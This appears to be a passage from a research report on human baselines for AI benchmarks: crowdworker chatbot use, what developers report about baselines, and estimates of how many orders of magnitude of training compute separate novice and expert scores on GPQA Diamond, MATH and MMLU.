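Online participants may also use AI when researchers don't want them to. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs, and looked for signs that people had used a chatbot to write at least one answer.

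| Platform | People | Suspected AI use | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 50 | 8% | 3 to 19% |
| Mechanical Turk | 49 | 84% | 71 to 91% |

Every participant had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a good record does not protect against chatbot use. The researchers could not confirm which answers came from a chatbot. Earlier estimates for Mechanical Turk were lower. Veselovsky and colleagues, for example, put the share at 33 to 46% on a text summarisation task.

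Suppose researchers repeated MMLU's crowdworker study with workers able to use a chatbot that scores 90%, and those who answered without it again averaged 34.5%. If 8% of workers used the chatbot for every question, the overall average would be 39%. If 84% did, it would be 81%, and the gap to the expert estimate of 89.8% would shrink from 55 points to nine. Actual chatbot use on a multiple-choice test may be lower, because clicking at random takes less effort than asking a chatbot. MMLU's own crowdworker score dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

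Chatbot use mainly affects novice baselines, since these usually come from crowdworkers, while experts more often work under supervision. It is also harder to detect than carelessness. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 182 Mechanical Turk workers in January 2025 and excluded 20 for failing more than one of five attention checks or averaging less than a second per answer. Such rules catch random clicking, but a chatbot can easily follow an instruction like "choose the second option". The paper notes that AI agents have since made online studies more difficult.

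Xu and Malkin tested several countermeasures:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** On Prolific, they detected no AI use among the 50 people who got this request. The drop from 8% is only four people, so it could be chance.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On Mechanical Turk this made the quality of the data worse.
- **Recording keystrokes and pasted text.** This was a relatively reliable way to detect AI-written answers, and the researchers recommend it.
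- **Attention checks with written answers.** Chatbots tend to answer even simple checks in a recognisable way, usually at greater length than people do.

They also tried the survey on AI agents that operate a browser by themselves. The agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer, but researchers can't rely on every agent doing so. For a multiple-choice benchmark, where there is little typing to record, the safest option is probably to test people in a supervised room.

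### What developers should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires AI developers to report the participants' qualifications, resources and time limits. For full credit, developers should also describe how they motivated participants, how long a typical question took and any problems they noticed, such as signs of poor effort. These requirements apply even if another organisation ran the baseline.

The standard's worked example is an invented group of 15 experts who have eight hours and internet access but no AI assistants, and are paid $200 an hour. Those who score above 80% get a $200 bonus, an eighth of their basic pay. Three experts from outside the group try the test first to help set the time limit. In a survey after the test, 14 of the 15 in the group rate their effort at eight out of ten or higher.

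*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people who lack time, tools or motivation may produce an artificially low baseline, making a model seem more dangerous than it is. If well-motivated virologists would score 60% on a test but tired, underpaid ones score 45%, a model that scores 50% appears to beat the experts. But the standard covers only what developers disclose, so a report could get full credit for honestly describing a badly run baseline.

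For any human baseline, researchers should record:

- **Pay:** the amount, whether it depends on the score, and when people receive it.
- **Time:** the limit, the time people actually took and, for tasks that take hours, their scores at several points.
- **Tools:** which ones people could use, which ones they did use, and whether the model had the same.
- **AI assistance:** the rule, how the researchers enforced it, and the average score with and without suspected users.
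- **Setting:** whether people worked at home or under supervision, alone or in teams, and any differences between sessions.
- **Effort:** people's own ratings, and the number of blank or implausibly fast answers.

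## Converting the gap between two human scores into training compute

To convert the gap between a novice score and an expert score into training compute, an analyst needs to know how fast model scores rise with compute. Denain's rates, the simplest to use, are about 12 percentage points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute on GPQA Diamond, for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 17 points per OOM on MATH Level 5. Two newer studies fit S-curves to MATH and MMLU scores, and these sometimes give quite different compute gaps for the same human scores.

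### GPQA Diamond

The original specialists scored 81.2% and the out-of-domain PhDs 21.9%. At 12 points per OOM of training compute, this 59.3-point gap equals 4.9 OOMs, a factor of almost 90,000. The specialists OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%, which reduces the gap to 4.0 OOMs and the compute factor by about nine tenths, to about 10,000.

The novice score is below the 25% that guessing would give. Raising it to 25% makes the gap between novices and experts 4.7 OOMs of training compute with the original specialists and 3.7 with OpenAI's.

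A new group of outsiders would probably score 22 to 34%. The straight line converts the gap between that range and the score of OpenAI's specialists into 3.0 to 4.0 orders of magnitude of training compute, which is probably the fairest estimate from this method.

Specialists scored 65% on GPQA's main set, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* also gives 74%, which leaves out questions that the specialists later identified as flawed. The gap from the outsiders' 34% is 2.6 OOMs of training compute with the first figure and 3.3 with the second, assuming that models improve at the same rate on both sets.

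Little data supports the rate near the expert line. In the table of models that Epoch AI published with the chart, no model with a compute estimate scores above 51%. If the trend line continued from there, a model would need about 10²⁸ FLOP to reach 81.2%.

The rate also depends heavily on which models are compared. Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% and Llama 3.1-70B scored 45% with about a fifth of the compute, which is 9 points per OOM. The earlier Llama 3-70B, for which Epoch AI lists the same compute as for Llama 3.1-70B, scored 38%. Comparing it with Llama 3.1-405B instead gives 19 points per OOM. The gap between the original specialists and the outsiders would be 6.7 OOMs at the first rate and 3.1 at the second. Each of the three scores has a standard error of two to four points, so neither pair of models is enough to determine the rate.

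### MATH

The Olympiad medallist scored 90% on MATH, and the student who dislikes mathematics scored 40%. At 17 points per OOM, that 50-point gap equals 2.9 OOMs of training compute, a factor of about 870. The gap is 1.5 OOMs, a factor of 30, if measured from the student who is ambivalent about mathematics (65%), and 0.9 OOMs, a factor of eight, if measured from the better of the two who like it (75%). The strongest of these three students gave only seven more correct answers than the weakest.

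The small sample matters just as much. The 50-point gap converts to 2.9 OOMs of training compute, but its margin of error runs from about 21 to 70 points, which converts to 1.2 to 4.1 OOMs, or a factor of 17 to 13,000.

The students also answered problems from all five levels of MATH, while Denain's rate is for Level 5, the hardest. For example, if the weak student would have scored 20% on Level 5 and the medallist 85%, the width would be 3.8 OOMs.

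#### A newer curve

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an S-curve to the MATH Level 5 scores of 785 models. On such a curve, the width depends on the log-odds of the two scores instead of the difference between them:

width = [L(expert score) − L(novice score)] / k

L(s) = ln((s − floor) / (ceiling − s))

Here k is the rise in log-odds per OOM, the floor is the score from random guessing, and the ceiling is the best achievable score. On MATH, the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%. Mertens and colleagues' curve has a k of about 1.22.

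The medallist's log-odds are 2.20 and the weakest student's are −0.41, so the width is 2.61 / 1.22 = 2.1 OOMs, compared with 2.9 on the straight line. Starting from the other two students gives widths of 1.3 and 0.9 OOMs.

The S-curve gives a smaller width because it is steepest in the middle, where it rises by about 30 points per order of magnitude of compute. Denain's 17 points per order of magnitude is an average that includes many weak models on the flat lower part of the curve. Epoch AI's table has no model with known compute above 58% on MATH Level 5, so his line is also an extrapolation at the medallist's level.

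The newer curve probably overstates the effect of compute, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the same kind of curve has a k of 1.01. When Mertens and colleagues allowed for each model's developer and release period, they got 0.79. If k on MATH fell in the same proportion, the three widths would be 2.7, 1.7 and 1.2 OOMs, much closer to those from the straight line. This correction is rough, because the two MMLU-Pro estimates also come from different fitting methods.

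The slope k may also vary with model size. Among models from major developers, k on MMLU-Pro was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. If novices scored 50% and experts 90% on a benchmark after a correction for guessing, the width would be 2.0 OOMs with the smaller models' slope and 4.7 OOMs with the larger models' slope. The larger models' slope may be more relevant near the expert line, because the models that reach it are usually larger.

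### MMLU

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) gives a compute curve for MMLU. Its five models used between 5.6 × 10²¹ and 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute and scored from 49% to 76%. All five were trained on the same collection of datasets, so differences between developers don't distort the curve.

The curve has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of about 94% because some questions are faulty, and a k of 0.80. It crosses the human scores at these amounts of compute:

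| Human score on MMLU | FLOP at the crossing |
|---|---|
| 34.5% (Mechanical Turk workers) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 57.2% (four people hired through Surge AI) | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 84% (the fifth person, whom the researchers excluded) | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 89.8% (estimate from exam percentiles) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The range up to the exam estimate therefore spans 5.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute if it starts at the crowdworkers' score, 3.6 if it starts at the score of the four hired participants, and 1.2 if it starts at the fifth's. Starting at the average of all five hired participants (62.6%) gives 3.2 OOMs. Using the crowdworkers instead of the four hired participants widens the range by a factor of more than 100 in compute.

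Only the 57.2% crossing is within the range of compute that Fang and colleagues tested. The crowdworkers' score requires extrapolating 1.7 orders of magnitude below the smallest model tested, and the exam estimate requires extrapolating 1.9 orders of magnitude above the largest.

Near the top of the score range, the compute estimates depend heavily on the ceiling used in the fit. Fitting the same five models with a ceiling of 100% puts the exam estimate further from the ceiling and reduces the three widths to about 5.3, 3.0 and 0.8 OOMs.

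Letting models look things up also changes the curve. When Fang and colleagues gave their models documents from the training data to consult, MMLU scores improved on average by as much as they would have with about five times the training compute. The benefit was smallest for the largest model, equivalent to 2.9 times the compute. Going from 61% to 82% took 2.1 OOMs of compute with the documents, compared with about 1.9 on the original curve. A search tool therefore lowers the compute needed to reach both human scores but changes the compute gap between them much less.

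### The widths side by side

The table gives the width of each range on a straight line and on an S-curve. For MMLU, the straight line has the slope of the steepest part of Fang and colleagues' curve, about 14 points per OOM. The MATH participants each had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator.

| Benchmark | Novice line | Expert line | Straight line (OOMs) | S-curve (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
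| GPQA Diamond | 21.9%: out-of-domain PhDs with web access and over half an hour per question | 81.2%: specialists whose answers helped decide which questions stayed in | 4.9 | No value |
| GPQA Diamond | 21.9%: the same outsiders | 69.7%: OpenAI's experts with PhDs, number and time limit unreported | 4.0 | No value |
| GPQA Diamond | 25%: chance level | 81.2%: the original specialists | 4.7 | Unlimited |
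| GPQA Diamond | 25%: chance level | 69.7%: OpenAI's experts | 3.7 | Unlimited |
| MATH | 40%: one student who dislikes mathematics | 90%: one Olympiad gold medallist | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| MATH | 65%: one student who is ambivalent | 90%: the same medallist | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 75%: one student who likes mathematics | 90%: the same medallist | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 34.5%: Mechanical Turk workers, number and conditions unreported | 89.8%: estimate from exam percentiles, no participants | 4.0 | 5.7 |
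| MMLU | 57.2%: four people paid by the hour, 100 questions each, no web search | 89.8%: the same estimate | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 84%: one person from the same company, same conditions | 89.8%: the same estimate | 0.4 | 1.2 |

On MMLU alone, the gap between novice and expert varies from 1.2 to 5.7 OOMs of training compute, depending on which novice score is used. That is nearly the whole range of 0.4 to 5.7 OOMs, so we can learn little from the range about differences between science, mathematics and general knowledge.

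### Scores at or below chance

The S-curve has no value for the 21.9% on GPQA Diamond because the formula would take the logarithm of a negative number. At exactly 25%, the width is infinite. Raising the novice line to chance (25%) therefore helps only when a straight line is used instead of the S-curve.

An S-curve probably describes how GPQA Diamond scores rise with compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted one to the benchmark's capability boundary, roughly the best score that models reach at each level of compute. A more flexible curve gave largely similar results.

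Just above chance, the width is extremely sensitive to the novice score. Suppose a curve has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a steepest slope of 12 points per OOM. With the expert line at 81.2%, the width would be:

| Novice score | Width |
|---|---|
| 26% | 8.4 OOMs |
| 27% | 7.3 OOMs |
| 30% | 5.8 OOMs |
| 34% | 4.8 OOMs |

On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, one percentage point is two questions. Two more lucky guesses could thus remove a whole OOM from the width.

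Some real models score below chance. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6% and DeepSeek LLM 67B scored 21%, both trained with somewhat less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI attributes such results to models failing to understand the question format. A model that scores 21.9% for this reason hasn't reached the level of a chemist attempting physics questions.

### Pooling many benchmarks

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's capability scores from March 2026 can be used to combine benchmarks. Converting the distances between the Lab's tiers into orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute requires knowing how much capability each OOM adds. Ho and colleagues estimated this from three families of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168 units per natural-log unit of compute, or 0.39 units per OOM, with the families ranging from about 0.28 to 0.46 units per OOM.

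| Range | Distance | Width at the average rate | Width across the three families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled generalist to domain expert | 1.00 | 2.6 OOMs | 2.2 to 3.6 |
| Average human to domain expert | 1.99 | 5.1 OOMs | 4.3 to 7.2 |
| Average human to top performer | 3.98 | 10.3 OOMs | 8.6 to 14.4 |

The Lab and Ho and colleagues fitted their scales separately, but the scales are close. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.81 on the Lab's scale and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale. The uncertainty about the people is much larger than this difference, because the top performer's position depends on two individuals.

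The first row roughly matches the people tested on GPQA Diamond, where the straight line gave 4.0 or 4.9 OOMs. The pooled figure of 2.6 is lower partly because the skilled generalist's capability also reflects tests that educated outsiders do well on, such as school-level word problems.

### Better methods in newer models

On a chart of real models, the two crossing points usually come from an older model and a newer one. The newer model needed less compute than it would have with the older training method, so the chart understates the compute range for a single method.

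Suppose one model reached the novice line in 2023 and another reached the expert line two years later with 1,000 times the training compute. The gap is then three orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute. If better methods also multiplied effective compute by six each year, Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the gap in effective compute is 4.6 OOMs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach each capability level, and finds that this falls by 1.76 OOMs a year. At that rate, the same gap would be 6.5 OOMs of effective compute.

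Work by Mertens and colleagues helps explain why such estimates differ so much. They attribute a gain of only 7.5 times to methods that spread across the whole field between early 2023 and late 2024. But the least compute that a major developer's model used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro (15% after correction for guessing) fell by a factor of 50, or nearly 8,000 if small developers are included.

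The training compute matched to the novice score of 15% depends heavily on which model an analyst chooses. The analyst could use the first model to reach that score or the most efficient one from a major developer, and the second choice would widen the range by 1.7 orders of magnitude.

Models of similar age can also score very differently. On MATH Level 5, Llama 3-70B scored 22% and Qwen2.5-72B, released five months later, scored 58% with the same compute. At Denain's rate, that difference equals 2.1 orders of magnitude of compute, more than the gap between the ambivalent student and the medallist. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after accounting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency on MATH used compute 186 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Finding where the models' curve crosses a human score therefore requires many models.

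### Reasoning models

Denain's trends leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies that made them knows how much compute they used. Reasoning models like o1 get extra training that rewards correct solutions, and they work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-curve to one developer's non-reasoning models to estimate how much training compute they would have needed to match a reasoning model. By this estimate, matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would have taken about nine times GPT-4o's compute. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

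If an ordinary model marks the novice line and a reasoning model marks the expert line, this reduces the width of the 21.9%–81.2% range from 4.9 OOMs to about 4.1.

Epoch AI's estimate also implies that OpenAI's models improved faster with compute than Denain's line suggests. Two versions of GPT-4o scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, and OpenAI reported 77.3% for o1. If a ninefold increase in compute produced that 28-point gain, the rate is almost 30 points per OOM, and the gap between the original specialists and the outsiders corresponds to only two OOMs. Better methods in OpenAI's later models may account for part of the faster improvement.

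For Anthropic's Claude models, estimates ranged from no gain to a 100-fold gain. About half of the gain came from extended thinking, which made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much when answering.

Reasoning helped greatly on competition mathematics but made little difference on GeoBench, which tests identifying where photographs were taken. Leaving out reasoning models would therefore overstate the width more in mathematics than in geography.

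These omissions matter more as reasoning models become the norm. Since September 2024, the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with six for models without reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale. At their average rate, achieving that gain with an unchanged method would have taken almost 30 times as much compute.

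### Undisclosed compute

Developers often reveal the least about the models closest to the expert line. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for any Claude model, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its figure for Mistral Large starts from a newspaper report that training cost less than 20 million euros.

Mertens and colleagues filled some of these gaps with estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models, and acknowledged that they are very uncertain. They also repeated their analysis without them. The two versions have different top models on MMLU-Pro, so the rate of improvement since Llama 2-70B differs too:

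| Top model | Compute | Gain over Llama 2-70B | Additional compute | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, estimated | 10^27.6 FLOP | 54 points | 3.7 OOMs | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3, from published figures | 10^25.8 FLOP | 43 points | 1.9 OOMs | 23 |

A 40-point gap between novices and experts would equal 2.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute at the first rate and 1.8 at the second. The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute may be too high. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, the rate would be about 20 points per OOM and the gap would equal 2.0 OOMs.

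### An estimate from neuron counts

Some people have tried to estimate the human range in compute without using benchmark scores at all. tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, a short post on LessWrong, uses differences in the number of neurons in people's brains. The calculation covers the distance from the median person to a world-historical genius:

1. The number of neurons in the cortex varies between people with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 to 17%. The model uses 17%.
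2. Brain volume, a stand-in for the number of neurons, explains about 5 to 15% of the variance in intelligence test results. The model uses 5%.
3. If neuron counts had to explain all of the variance, they would need to vary 1/√0.05 = 4.47 times as much. That makes the SD of this "effective neuron count" 76%.
4. The most extreme of ten billion people would be about 6.5 SDs above the median, so their effective count would be 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the median.
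5. A language model with six times the parameters needs about 36 times the compute, because it should also have six times the training data. That is about 1.5 OOMs.

The last step follows the standard rule, explained in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), that developers who double the number of parameters should also double the number of training tokens. But a genius doesn't receive six times as many years of schooling as everyone else. If only the number of parameters grew, the gap would be 0.8 OOMs of training compute.

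The fourth step has a bigger problem, which is that on a bell curve with an SD of 76%, about 9% of people would have fewer than zero effective neurons. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve, avoids negative counts. With the same inputs, the genius then has almost 140 times the median count, and the distance is 4.3 OOMs instead of 1.5.

| Version of the calculation | Median to genius |
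|---|---|
| As published | 1.5 OOMs |
| Brain volume explains 15% of the variance | 1.2 OOMs |
| Neuron counts have an SD of 10% | 1.2 OOMs |
| Training data stays the same | 0.8 OOMs |
| Log-normal distribution | 4.3 OOMs |

Commenters on the post debated which distribution is right. Intelligence would follow a bell curve if the factors behind it add up, and something closer to a log-normal distribution if they multiply one another. tickybob argued for the bell curve because intelligence test results follow one. Another commenter replied that test publishers rescale the raw results to produce that curve, so it doesn't reveal the underlying distribution. tickybob also cited genetic evidence that many small effects add up, but they could add up on a logarithmic scale.

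Another commenter objected that neuron counts change little after birth, while people learn nearly everything they know later. A language model likewise has the same number of parameters before and after training, although training gives it all its ability. At best, the neuron-count model estimates differences in capacity between people with equal training, so it can't explain the gap between a chemist and a physicist on chemistry questions.

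### An estimate from standard deviations

Redwood Research's essay gives another estimate that doesn't depend on a human benchmark score. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. At the essay's preferred rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM of effective compute, that distance corresponds to 4.2 OOMs.

Changing the rate moves the result a lot:

| SDs per OOM | Basis | Median to best of two million |
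|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rounded estimate from exams | 5.0 OOMs |
| 1.2 | The essay's preferred figure | 4.2 OOMs |
| 2 | Low estimate from brain size or AlphaGo Zero | 2.5 OOMs |
| 4 | High estimate from AlphaGo Zero | 1.3 OOMs |
| 6 | High estimate from brain size | 0.8 OOMs |

The 4.2 OOM figure may be too high for ability alone. In the essay, each OOM of effective compute also provides three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast. A developer who used all the compute to make one model more able would presumably gain more than 1.2 SDs per OOM.

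The two approaches cover different distances, because tickybob's genius is the best of ten billion people and the essay's top practitioner is the best of two million. Over the same 5 SDs, the published neuron model gives 1.4 OOMs and the log-normal version gives 3.3. The log-normal figure is fairly close to the essay's 4.2, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the neuron model concerns intelligence in the whole population and the essay's rule concerns ability within a profession.

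The essay also assumes that ordinary AI progress adds about 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year. At that pace, AI would take about three and a half years to go from the level of the median practitioner to that of the best if the distance is 4.2 OOMs, or 14 months if it is the neuron model's 1.4 OOMs.
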